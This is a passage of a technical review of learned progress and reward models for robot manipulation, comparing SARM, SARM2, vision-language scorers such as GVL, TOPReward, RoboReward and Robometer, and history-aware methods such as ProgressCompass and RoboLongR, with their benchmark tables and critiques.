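A shirt-folding task might have three stages and two demonstrations. In the first demonstration, which lasts 100 seconds, the operator flattens the shirt in 20 seconds, folds it in 65 and puts it away in 15. In the second, which lasts 200 seconds, the same stages take 160, 30 and 10 seconds. Flattening takes up 20% of the first demonstration and 80% of the second, so its average share is 0.5. Folding gets (0.65 + 0.15)/2 = 0.4, and putting the shirt away gets (0.15 + 0.05)/2 = 0.1.

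| Moment | Time label, quick | Time label, slow | Stage label, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway through flattening | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Shirt flat | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Halfway through folding | 0.525 | 0.875 | 0.70 |
| Shirt folded | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Shirt put away | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Labels within a stage still depend on time, so a pause during flattening still counts as progress. Shorter stages limit this error. Chen, Yu and colleagues used two lists of stages. The longest stage in the five-stage list is folding, at 55% of the task, while the longest in the eight-stage list is flattening, at 26%.

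### Estimating the stage, then the progress within it

SARM uses two networks of the same design. The stage estimator outputs a probability for each stage, and the most probable stage is the prediction. The within-stage estimator receives this prediction and outputs a number τ between 0 and 1 for how much of the stage is done. The progress score is then P(k−1) + α(k) × τ. In the example above, a shirt halfway through folding should give stage 2 and τ = 0.5, so the score is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.70. If the stage estimator wrongly chose the last stage, the score would be at least 0.90 for any τ.

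Both networks receive the first image of the attempt and eight recent ones taken a second apart, along with the robot's joint positions. A fixed, pretrained image network first turns the images into embeddings. The researchers borrowed ReWiND's reversed clips and, like ReWiND, marked only the first frame's position. The model is small, with about 60 million parameters, and trains on a single gaming graphics card. Adding images from the robot's wrist cameras didn't improve it.

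### How well SARM's scores match real attempts

Chen, Yu and colleagues trained the model on 500 shirt-folding demonstrations with five stages and another 200 with eight, holding out a tenth of each for testing. One of their two accuracy measures, the error on demonstrations, is the average squared difference between the score and the stage label, so an error of 0.009 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.09.

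For the other measure, the rollout score, they collected 36 attempts by a real robot: 12 successes, 12 partial successes and 12 failures. A fixed rule then classified the attempts using their progress scores. An attempt counted as a success if its final score was above 0.8 and its average over the last third was above 0.6. The rule split the remaining attempts at the median of their average scores, counting the higher half as partial successes and the lower half as failures. The rollout score is the number of correct classifications minus the number of wrong ones, divided by 36. A perfect model gets 1, and random guessing gets about −0.33.

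| Reward model | Error on demonstrations | Rollout score |
|---|---|---|
| VLC, trained to score later frames higher | 0.083 | −0.33 |
| VICtoR, which matches images to descriptions of motions | 0.079 | 0.00 |
| GVL, a general vision-language model given shuffled frames | 0.064 | −0.39 |
| REDS, which uses stages but gives a step-shaped reward | 0.036 | 0.16 |
| LIV, which Ma and others pretrained on kitchen videos | 0.021 | 0.33 |
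| ReWiND | 0.019 | 0.50 |
| SARM | 0.009 | 0.94 |
| SARM without reversed clips | 0.008 | 0.67 |
| SARM with changed brightness | 0.015 | 0.78 |

SARM classified 35 of the 36 attempts correctly, while ReWiND classified 27 correctly. ReWiND correctly classified every success but only seven of the 12 failures. In one failed attempt, the robot had almost finished folding when it crumpled the shirt and then put it in the corner anyway. ReWiND gave this ending a high score, while SARM's score stayed close to the real state of the shirt.

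The demonstration errors favour SARM somewhat, because the test used SARM's own kind of label as the truth. The rollout scores are better evidence, since they depend on what happened to the shirt, but the printed scores for two baselines don't match the detailed counts. The counts show that REDS classified 27 attempts correctly, which would give it a score of 0.50, not 0.16. The counts for VICtoR give −0.17, not 0.00. SARM still leads clearly, but ReWiND may not be the only runner-up.

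The version without reversed clips had a slightly lower error on demonstrations but misclassified six attempts, compared with one for the version with reversed clips. Anyone choosing between them by error on demonstrations would have picked the worse reward model. People rarely lose progress when they demonstrate a task, so a test on demonstrations can't show that a model fails to detect setbacks.

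The researchers also raised or lowered the brightness of each frame by up to 0.3. SARM then classified 32 attempts correctly, still more than ReWiND did under normal brightness. This is encouraging for a robot that works at different times of day, but the test was mild. Real changes of light also bring shadows and reflections. The overhead camera also never moved, and the success classifiers for gears did worst when the camera position changed.

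Stage labels helped much less in a shorter task, taking dishes out of a rack. SARM's error was 0.013 and ReWiND's was 0.018. SARM classified 30 of 36 attempts correctly and ReWiND 28, a difference that could easily be chance. The smaller benefit fits the explanation that time labels do the most harm when demonstrations vary a lot in length, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

The amount and variety of data may matter more than the number of stages. A model trained only on the smaller eight-stage set had a rollout score of 0.11, while one trained only on the larger five-stage set reached 0.78. *ARM* (2026), which introduces a competing model, reports that SARM's score jumps at stage boundaries and misses small setbacks within a stage.

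### Stages that many tasks share

SARM needs a new list of stages, new annotations and new training for every task. In *SARM2*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) replace the task-specific stages with 21 action primitives, such as picking, placing, folding, pressing and sweeping. They found these in 200 hours of recordings from 100 tasks, and the primitives cover more than 90% of that time. For training, they took three hours of examples of each primitive and three hours of actions that fit none of them, which form a 22nd class.

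The stage estimator now predicts which primitive the robot is performing, so it can work on a new task without new stage marks. A separate value model receives this prediction, the task name, images from three cameras and the joint positions. The value model contains ten small networks called experts. At each moment, a gate chooses two experts and combines their outputs. The primitives fall into eight groups, each with its own gate, so the model can judge folding differently from sweeping.

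Knowing the primitive doesn't reveal how far the task has advanced, because a robot may pick up something ten times in one task. SARM2 therefore goes back to time for its training target, which is the share of the time still remaining:

target = −(T − t)/T = t/T − 1

This is the old time label shifted down by 1. In the earlier example, the flattened shirt is labeled −0.8 in the quick demonstration and −0.2 in the slow one, so the labels disagree again, a problem SARM had removed. Chen, Zheng and colleagues chose this target because they found it easier to adapt to attempts of different lengths. They expect the predicted primitive to help the model interpret the images, but it doesn't correct the labels.

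They tested the model on ten tasks, five of them common in robot research and five unusual, such as putting away an umbrella. They also classified 36 real attempts at each of two tasks, using the same rule as for SARM.

| Reward model | Error on ten tasks | Rollout score, folding shorts | Rollout score, cleaning a whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.036 | 0.167 | 0.222 |
| Robometer, tuned on the ten tasks | 0.043 | 0.667 | 0.000 |
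| SARM2 without the stage estimator | 0.034 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| SARM2 with one gate for all primitives | 0.026 | 0.611 | 0.333 |
| SARM2 | 0.020 | 0.833 | 0.667 |

SARM2 correctly classified 33 attempts at folding shorts and 30 at cleaning the whiteboard. According to the paper's summary, it reduces error by 80% compared with the strongest baselines. That figure roughly fits the comparison with general vision-language models before tuning, but the reduction compared with ReWiND is 44%. The paper doesn't test the original SARM, whose error of 0.009 comes from a different task with different labels. It is therefore unclear how much accuracy, if any, SARM2 loses by using shared primitives on a task whose stages someone has marked.

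The stage estimator identified the right primitive 85% of the time overall. Its accuracy was 98% for folding a T-shirt, but only 71% for setting a table and 58% for the umbrella. The primitives come from a two-armed robot at a table, and the researchers say another kind of robot would need a new set. Their model also had trouble with crumpled shorts. During the first attempts to flatten them, the score often stayed level or became noisy because the model couldn't detect whether the cloth was getting flatter.

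The researchers adapted SARM2 to the robot's own mistakes before using it to improve a policy over several rounds. They recorded about 100 attempts by the weakest policy, divided them into segments and marked each as fast progress, slow progress, adjustment or mistake. This took two to three hours. They could also use the labels to express preferences that can't be expressed through time. In some attempts, the robot held the whiteboard by an unstable part of its stand and risked tipping it over. The researchers marked these segments as adjustment, with no reward, even though the board was getting cleaner.

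### What people still have to supply

All five main methods work from camera images, so they avoid a formula's need for sensors on the drawer and the cup. They also take the relative size of the rewards from recordings, whereas the author of a formula has to guess the weights. The methods differ in what they ask of people:

| Method | What people supply for a task | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|
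| VIP | A picture of the finished task | Having to write or label a reward for each new task |
| ReWiND | An instruction, plus demonstrations of related tasks in the same workspace | Treating lost progress as progress |
| TimeRewarder | About 100 successful videos in the main tests | Giving credit for failed grasps |
| SARM | Hundreds of demonstrations with stage boundaries | Different labels for the same state |
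| SARM2 | Demonstrations without stage marks, and later about 100 labelled attempts | New stage annotations for every task |

Marking stages takes more work than using time labels but less than scoring every image. Watching 500 two-minute videos once at normal speed takes an annotator about 17 hours. Drawing a progress curve over each video might take about as long, but each person uses the curve's scale differently. With stage boundaries, annotators can still disagree about when the shirt is flat, but the formula sets whether a flat shirt is worth 0.4 or 0.6.

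For a single long task on a fixed workbench, the shirt-folding results justify the hours spent labeling data for SARM. ReWiND is more practical for a household robot with many tasks because it can score a new task from an instruction alone, but it still depends on demonstrations from the same workspace. When the researchers trained it only on Open-X, without those demonstrations, its ranking correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.18.

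## Using one vision-language model to score many tasks

ReWiND needs local demonstrations, which would be a serious obstacle for a household robot because someone would have to record more in every new kitchen. Several groups have therefore tried to build one reward model for all tasks. The model takes a video of an attempt and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the drawer", and returns a score. To set a new task, a person only has to write a new instruction.

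Most of these reward models start from a vision-language model that a company has trained on huge numbers of images and texts. Such a model can recognise cups, drawers and towels from many angles, which is hard to learn from a few hundred demonstrations. But it normally produces text, so researchers need a reliable way to get a number from it.

### Asking for a percentage

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) tested the obvious way to score a robot video, which is to show a vision-language model the frames and ask how complete the task is in each. The model tended to give steadily rising percentages for every video, regardless of how well the robot did.

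GVL (Generative Value Learning) gives a vision-language model 30 frames in random order, and the model scores each with a whole number from 0 to 100. Since the model can't infer the scores from the order, it has to use what each frame shows. The prompt still identifies the first frame, because otherwise frames of a drawer opening could equally show it closing. GVL needs no training, though adding solved examples to the prompt improves the scores, even when the examples show people instead of robots.

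To test GVL on many robots, the researchers introduced value-order correlation (VOC), which compares the order of the scores with the order of the frames in a successful demonstration. A VOC of 1 means the scores rise throughout, and −1 means they fall throughout. With Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, GVL had a clearly positive VOC on most of 50 public robot datasets.

VOC needs no human labels, which explains its popularity, but it relies on the same assumption as time labels. A program that ignored the images and counted frames would get a perfect VOC. Shuffling the frames removes this shortcut from GVL, but many later models receive them in order.

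### Reading the probability of "True"

GVL works much less well with smaller, openly available models. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that these models understand the videos but are bad at writing numbers. Their prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the task and asks whether this is true. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so TOPReward reads off the probability of "True" and takes its logarithm:

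r(t) = log p("True" | video up to frame t, instruction)

Repeating this for increasingly long parts of the video gives a curve. To turn it into a progress score, the researchers rescale each curve so that its lowest point is 0 and its highest is 1. Suppose the logarithms are −5, −3 and −1 at three moments of a successful attempt, and −9, −8.5 and −8 in a failed one. After rescaling, both attempts score 0, 0.5 and 1. The rescaled curve therefore can't show whether the robot succeeded, and it can only be computed after the attempt ends. Comparing attempts, or rewarding a robot while it practises, requires the raw values.

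On 497 successful recordings of 113 tasks, TOPReward had a VOC of 0.94 with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters, while GVL had 0.32 with the same model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a different collection of recordings, GVL did better, with 0.57 to TOPReward's 0.43. Chen, Harrison and colleagues suspect that the cause is the chat formatting Google's interface adds to every prompt. Adding such formatting to the open models' prompts, without changing the question, also lowered their scores substantially.

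### Grading finished attempts from 1 to 5

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a model to grade each attempt once, at the end. The table gives their scale, with possible examples for putting a cup in a drawer and closing it:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No relevant change | The robot moved a spoon instead |
| 2 | A small, insufficient change | The drawer is slightly open |
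| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet | The cup is in the drawer, which is wide open |
| 4 | One minor requirement is unmet | The cup is inside, but the drawer has a small gap |
| 5 | Every requirement is met | The cup is inside the closed drawer |

The five-level score was chosen after a comparison of learned rewards on three simulated tasks. Policies trained with a five-level or continuous score did nearly as well as those trained with the simulator's true success signal. Policies trained with a learned success-or-failure label did significantly worse.

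Most public robot recordings show successes, so a model trained on them alone could learn to give everything a 5. To create examples of failure, the researchers first kept each video and changed the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets partial credit for "place pepper in the shelf" and a 1 for "clean the pot on the stove". GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, described the video and planned the alternatives. A small Qwen model then wrote an instruction for each score from 1 to 4, and GPT-5 mini checked the results. The researchers also made failures by keeping the original instruction and cutting the video short.

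Neither method produces a video of a robot dropping a cup or knocking it over. For natural failures, the researchers added recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people score robot policies on real tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on the full set of 45,072 examples. Removing the shortened videos from the training data raised the smaller model's average error on the benchmark from 0.85 levels to 1.08, and removing both kinds of artificial failure raised it to 1.45.

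The benchmark contains 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot, with task descriptions that don't appear in the training data. A person checked every label. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues tested 22 models, including these:

| Model | Average error, all data | Average error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
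| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before this training | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The overall column may make GPT-5 mini and the RoboReward models look more accurate than they are. GPT-5 mini helped create and filter the labels, and the people checking them could read its reasons before deciding. On RoboArena, where people gave the scores, the training reduced the 8B model's error only from 0.85 to 0.77. The general models tested date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

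RoboReward 8B's accuracy varied a lot between datasets. Its scores were off by 0.10 levels on one set of pick-and-place tasks but by 1.39 levels on a two-armed robot handling a towel, so it would need testing on laundry tasks before being used for them.

### Scoring the change between two images

A general model can also score the change between two images, as TimeRewarder does for a single task. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, VLAC. Its training data included many examples of stalled or reversed progress and many videos paired with the wrong instruction. The same network also chooses the robot's actions. On four real tasks, VLAC raised the success rate from about 30% to about 90% within 200 practice attempts, and to as much as 100% with human help.

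In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a similar model on 35 million samples from robots, simulations and videos of people. The model uses images of the start and the goal to estimate the "hop" in progress between two states. It only partly achieves the aim of scoring new tasks from an instruction alone, because it also needs a goal image and some adaptation to each new task.

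A model that compares two images doesn't have to estimate how complete the whole task is. But errors can build up when the estimated changes are added together, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey. If a model overestimates each of 50 changes by 0.01, the total is off by 0.5, or half the task.

### Learning from comparisons between attempts

Robots that practise produce many failed attempts, and labels based on elapsed time misstate their progress. A robot that drops the cup halfway through isn't 100% done when the recording ends. *Robometer* solves this with comparisons. A successful attempt is better than a failed one at the same task, so nobody has to decide whether the failure deserves a score of 0.3 or 0.5.

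The model trains on pairs of videos with one instruction and predicts which video fulfils it better. The pairs come from three sources:

- two attempts at the same task with different outcomes, such as a demonstration and a failure;
- videos of two different tasks, where only one matches the instruction;
- a demonstration and a copy with part of it played backwards, as in ReWiND.

The model also learns to predict a progress score and a success label for each frame. For demonstrations, the progress target is the usual time label. The target is 0 throughout videos of the wrong task, and it falls during reversed parts. Every video contributes eight frames because the model might otherwise learn that longer videos are better or worse.

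The training set, RBM-1M, has over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, as well as videos of people. The starting point is Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters. For testing, the researchers recorded 976 new attempts at three universities, with five types of robot and with human hands. They measured VOC on the successful attempts. They also measured how well the final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance:

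| Model | VOC | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GVL, using GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| VLAC | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| ReWiND, trained on RBM-1M | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Robo-Dopamine, without its goal image | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The best ranking score in the table, 0.64, means that the model puts 82% of pairs in the right order if there are no ties. Robometer's developers ran the comparison, and they tested Robo-Dopamine without an input it was designed to use. But Robometer also beat RoboReward, with a ranking score of 0.55, when both were trained on RoboReward's data, so Robometer's larger training set explains only part of its lead.

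TOPReward's VOC of 0.40 is far below the 0.94 that Chen, Harrison and colleagues measured with the same Qwen model on their own recordings. Robometer's version of VOC requires the scores to rise in a nearly straight line, while TOPReward's depends only on their order. Differences in prompt formatting may also have contributed to the gap. TOPReward's low ranking score is harder to attribute to such differences, since that measure doesn't depend on the shape of the curve.

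The researchers also tested Robometer with parts of its training removed. With progress labels alone, VOC was 0.93 and the ranking score was 0.31. Adding comparisons without any failed attempts raised the ranking score to 0.54, and adding the failures raised it to 0.64. VOC stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 throughout, so, as with SARM's reversed clips, a measure based only on successful recordings showed almost none of the improvement.

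### Training policies with these scores

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues used RoboReward 8B to improve a pretrained policy on a real WidowX, a small robot arm. Neither of the two tasks was in the reward model's training data. They repeated the training with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, and with a person judging success, and then tested each policy 20 times:

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
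|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

With 20 trials, chance could explain the gap between RoboReward and the person on either task, but the improvement over the starting policy is too large for that. Gemini's mistakes were often basic. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed, and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. When prompted to describe the first video, it output that the gripper had closed around the handle and pulled, apparently based on what usually happens when a gripper approaches a handle.

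In one Robometer experiment, a policy on a different arm learned to put a bowl on a table. Its success rate rose from 20% to 85% in about 45 minutes, compared with 55% when RoboReward 4B supplied the reward. A person only had to reset the scene, because the reward model also determined when an attempt had succeeded. RoboReward gave false rewards for handling the wrong object, which ended attempts early. Among policies trained on fixed sets of good and bad recordings, those that used Robometer's scores succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as those that used the best alternative.

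A more demanding comparison comes from Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 24 datasets to give a progress score in steps of 0.1, then used it to improve a cloned policy in simulation. They trained the same policy with several other rewards:

| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| None (the cloned policy) | 55.6% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
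| Robometer | 57.4% |
| Large Reward Models, progress score | 58.9% |
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

The policy was slightly worse after training with two of the general reward models. The differences are small, and Wu and colleagues trained only one policy for each reward, so another run might change the ranking. Even the simulator's reward added only five points, which left little room for the reward models to differ much.

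They also tested their model on real robots without any live practice. For each of four tasks, they recorded 60 attempts by the cloned policy and scored up to ten frames from each. The average of the three highest scores became the attempt's grade. They copied the best attempts several times into the training data, kept the useful opening part of others, discarded the worst and trained the policy by cloning again. They did the same with scores from the original Qwen3-VL, and tested every policy 60 times:

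| Task | Cloned policy | Scores from original Qwen3-VL | Scores from fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open a drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

On the tissue task, the original model did slightly better than the fine-tuned one, with 57 successes against 53. The gap is small enough to be chance, but the result shows that a general model can sometimes pick useful attempts without special training. The same model made the policy much worse at opening a drawer, which a test on tissues alone would not have revealed. The experiment doesn't include a policy trained on attempts that a person had sorted, so it doesn't show how much better the selection could have been.

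### Sensitivity to the prompt

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, asked Qwen3-VL-8B whether a simulated robot had fitted a nut onto a peg, and used the answers as the reward. During training, the reward rose while the true success rate stayed at zero. The model often labeled the task successful too early, sometimes as soon as the robot had picked up the object.

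Their method, Demo2Reward, improves the instruction instead of the model. A person marks the successful moments in three to ten demonstrations. A second vision-language model then sees some of the reward model's mistakes and rewrites the instruction, and the new version replaces the old one if it gets a higher value of

share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted

Because the weight is small, a false reward lowers the score far more than a missed success does. An instruction that makes the model reject everything therefore still scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. The search can get stuck on such an instruction, so the researchers run it ten times and keep the best result.

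On the can-placing task, the model accepted every success with the original instruction, but also 26.1% of the failures. With the new instruction, it rejected every failure but accepted only 68.8% of the successes. These figures come from the same three demonstrations that guided the search, so they are probably optimistic. A test on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot provides better evidence. After about 100 attempts, the robot's success rate was 20 percentage points higher than with the original instruction, and about the same as with a hand-defined success check.

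The improved instructions tend to describe what success looks like and which details to ignore. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because the model misidentified its color in the images. An instruction tuned to the model's errors could fail in different light or with a different camera, a risk Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge. The method also requires a few demonstrations and labels for every task, which general reward models are supposed to avoid.

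### The delay for each score

Large vision-language models take time to answer. Wu and colleagues measured about 0.36 seconds per progress score on a professional graphics card, so they requested a score every ten steps and reused it in between. Requesting one every five steps didn't improve the policy.

If a robot takes ten steps a second and the model is queried every ten steps, that is one query a second, which the model can handle. At 50 steps a second, ten steps take only 0.2 seconds, so the scores would fall behind. The robot would have to use each score for longer or wait until the attempt was over to get its scores.

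Scoring is much slower when the model writes longer answers. Wu and colleagues also trained a version that compares two images and writes a short explanation before choosing the better one. It took about seven seconds per query, so scoring a 50-second attempt at one query per second would take nearly six minutes.

### How long the tasks are

Most of these results come from short tasks. In the WidowX experiments, an attempt lasted at most 70 steps, and the timestamps in Gemini's descriptions of three attempts end after only three to eight seconds. Moving a bowl or pulling out a tissue is also a single short action, unlike folding laundry or assembling a box. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues describe RoboReward as a model for short tasks and leave longer ones to future work. These results are good evidence that one model can reward many short skills, but they don't show that it can guide a robot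 through a long task.

Robometer does test a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer's rewards but stayed at 20% with RoboReward's. However, Robometer scored each stage separately. Another vision-language model split the instruction into two, and the system moved to the second part when Robometer detected success on the first. This is a sensible way to extend a short-task model, provided the stages are easy to name and the system doesn't move on too early. Robometer also seems to have trouble with harder tasks. It detected failures least reliably in towel folding, and it did poorly on whiteboard cleaning in SARM2's tests.

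For longer tasks with more searching, the evidence comes from simulation. In *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained robots to find and pick up objects in unfamiliar simulated houses. In their method, VLLR, a language model divides the task into subgoals, and a vision-language model estimates progress from the last two camera images. The robot earns a reward only when the estimate exceeds its previous maximum. A false estimate of 0.9 would therefore prevent most later rewards, so the method first removes isolated spikes, such as the 0.9 in the sequence 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2.

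Querying the model at every training step would have taken too much compute, so Yong and colleagues used it for only the first 200,000 steps, to give the value function a reasonable start. For the rest of training, up to 50 million steps, the robot received a true success signal from the simulator and a small bonus for being confident in its choice of action.

On the task of finding and fetching an object, the cloned policy succeeded 14.0% of the time. Reinforcement learning with the success signal alone raised this to 65.2%. Success was 68.0% with the vision-language model's progress scores but no confidence bonus, and 70.7% with the full method. Most of the improvement in success came from the simulator's signal, which isn't available in a real kitchen. The scores had a clearer effect on speed, as a measure that gives less credit to slower successes rose from 54.7 to 63.8. The language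 model also received a map of the rooms and objects, and the robot could pick things up with a single command, so the experiment provides little evidence about long tasks that depend on careful handling.

Longer tasks also leave larger gaps between the video frames these models receive. Eight frames spread over a ten-second attempt are about 1.4 seconds apart, but over ten minutes the gap grows to 86 seconds. Even GVL's 30 frames would be about 21 seconds apart. Robometer always includes the newest frame, so its score can reflect what is visible now, but a two-second grasp earlier in the attempt will usually fall between frames. The scores also become coarser. A step of 0.1 covers a minute of a ten-minute task, and on a scale of 1 to 5, several stages of making an espresso must get the same grade.

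## Scoring tasks when one image does not show what was done

A closed drawer looks the same from outside whether or not the cup is inside. Unless something else in the image shows the difference, a reward model that scores only the current image has to give the same score to an untouched drawer, a finished task and a drawer that the robot closed empty.

Repeated actions cause the same difficulty. If a robot has to put away several identical cups, lifting the second looks much like lifting the first, although more of the task is done. The robot can also undo its own work. Suppose it puts a cup in a drawer, drags the cup out again with its cable sleeve and closes the drawer. A model that records only that the cup once went in would score the task as finished. The score should instead fall when the cup comes out, then recover if the robot reopens the drawer and puts the cup back.

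Progress therefore depends on the history of the attempt as well as on the current image. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a minimum for the error without that history. If two equally common situations look the same but differ in progress by δ, any score based on the image alone is off by at least δ/2 on average, because its distances from the two true values add up to at least δ. If a closed drawer is equally likely to mean a progress of 0 or 1, the average error is at least 0.5. A larger network can't lower this minimum, because the missing information isn't in the image.

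A handful of earlier frames can miss the moment that matters, and even models that receive the whole video often fail. *ProgressCompass* tested five reward models, including Robometer, TOPReward and VLAC, on 120 attempts at 24 tasks in which the current image isn't enough to judge progress. The models' average errors ranged from 15.6 to 31.0 points out of 100. In one attempt, the robot pressed a button eight times and the score stayed almost the same. When the researchers cut the videos into steps by hand and supplied the instruction and true starting score for each step, the average errors fell to between 3.4 and 6.7 points.

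Most of that improvement probably comes from supplying the correct step. The attempts average 4.6 steps, so always guessing the midpoint of the correct step would give an error of about five points if progress rises evenly. When each step instead started from the model's own score for the end of the previous step, the errors fell by only 7% to 70%, depending on the model.

### What the memory has to contain

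A scorer can keep a compact record instead of storing the whole video. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues recommend recording which subgoals are complete, which remain and which the robot has undone. For the drawer, the record would include whether the cup is inside, which step is under way and when that step began. For repeated actions, it also needs a count.

The record can be a written list. In *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model that receives a few seconds of video at a time, along with its own previous notes on the steps and their status. Before giving a new score, the model updates the notes and can merge, split or reorder the steps.

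*ProgressCompass* also keeps written notes, but adds a check before each new entry. One vision-language model describes the current step and what the images should show when it is done. Robometer scores the frames since the step began, and another vision-language model checks whether the step is complete. The method reduced Robometer's average error from 25.4 points to 9.3 without retraining it. Removing the description of the expected result from the check doubled the error at the ends of steps, from 8.6 points to 17.2. The researchers didn't use these scores to train a policy.

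### Teaching a reward model the order of a task

Chen and colleagues designed RoboLongR to address the empty-drawer problem. Its reward model stores its memory as numbers inside the network and learns from demonstrations in both the right and the wrong order. Training uses 20 demonstrations for each of 88 simulated tasks, plus 4,000 real recordings from Open-X.

The method first divides each simulated demonstration into segments. Half the time, it also makes a copy in which two neighbouring segments have changed places. The copy keeps its normal targets up to the first misplaced frame, and every target after that is 0. In the first round of training, the normal target for frame t of T is (t/T)². If a drawer demonstration has three segments of equal length, the targets at the end of each segment are:

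| Original order | Target | Reordered copy | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 0.11 | Open the drawer | 0.11 |
| Put the object inside | 0.44 | Close the drawer | 0 |
| Close the drawer | 1 | Put the object inside | 0 |

The same closing movement gets a high target in one video and 0 in the other, so the network has to use what came before it.

The reordered copy differs from a real video of the mistake because its closing segment comes from a successful demonstration, so the object is already in the drawer when the segment begins. The network could learn to detect the sudden jump in the scene, which a real robot never produces. To discourage this, the researchers also replace some segments with the matching segment from another successful demonstration and keep the normal targets. These replacements also contain cuts, though they don't exactly match those in the reordered copies.

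The segments don't have to match real stages. The first training round uses equal segments. The second puts the boundaries where the model's score curve bends sharply and uses the model's rescaled scores as the new targets.

The network has to retain information about earlier events to use their order. One part compares up to 100 recent frames, or ten seconds on the real robot. A recurrent module carries forward a 512-number summary of earlier frames and resets when a new attempt begins.

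After cloning demonstrations of the new task, the policy practises with the progress score as its reward at every step. There is no bonus for finishing, so the robot can have an incentive to linger at a high score. The method does use a success-or-failure signal at the end of each attempt, but only to correct the reward model:

1. If an attempt fails although its score exceeded 0.65 at some point, the system stores it.
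2. If the next attempt at that task succeeds, or fails without exceeding 0.65, the system clears the store.
3. After three such failures in a row, one training update lowers the scores throughout all three attempts towards 0.

Because the update covers whole attempts, it also penalises their good parts. If the robot opened the drawer correctly three times and then closed it empty, the update lowers the score for opening it too.

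### Results in simulation and on a real arm

Chen and colleagues tested RoboLongR on 18 long simulated tasks that the reward model had not been trained on. They trained each policy with three random seeds and ran 50 tests per seed on each task. Before training, they had split the tasks into nine with strong physical prerequisites, such as storing an object in a drawer, and nine with a more flexible order, such as setting a table.

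| Training | All 18 tasks | Strong prerequisites | Flexible order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 7.8% | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| Terminal reward only | 6.8% | 7.1% | 6.5% |
| ReWiND | 22.6% | 23.6% | 21.6% |
| RoboLongR | 31.8% | 37.8% | 25.9% |

Practice with only a terminal reward left the policies slightly worse than cloning alone. On five of the tasks, the cloned policies had no successes to reinforce. ReWiND's dense score alone made a large difference. RoboLongR's additional gain was largest on tasks where order matters, as expected from its approach, but those tasks also differ from the others in how hard the objects are to handle.

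Another comparison used RoboLongR's network, trained instead to predict the stage, with a penalty whenever the predicted stage went backwards. It reached only 20.1%, so making the score follow the stages in order wasn't enough.

When RoboLongR's parts were removed one at a time, success fell most without reordered demonstrations, to 24.3%, close to ReWiND's level. It fell to 28.4% without the correction and to 28.9% without the recurrent memory. The memory's small effect is surprising for a method designed to use history, but the network could still compare the last 100 frames, which may have covered the important events in many attempts.

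The researchers also tested sensitivity to order directly, using 180 new demonstrations and a reordered copy of each. RoboLongR gave the correct version the higher average score in 90% of pairs, while ReWiND did so in 55%, close to chance. However, ReWiND had never trained on reordered videos, and some of the test's swaps were of a kind RoboLongR had trained on. This is good evidence that RoboLongR learned to detect reordered video, but weaker evidence that it detects a robot skipping a step.

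The real-robot test is more relevant to that question. Both methods learned from ten demonstrations per task and 120 practice attempts, and an annotator who didn't know which method was running judged ten test attempts per task. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

| Task | ReWiND | RoboLongR |
|---|---|---|
| Store an object in a drawer | 2 of 10 (6–51%) | 7 of 10 (40–89%) |
| Wipe a board | 5 of 10 (24–76%) | 7 of 10 (40–89%) |
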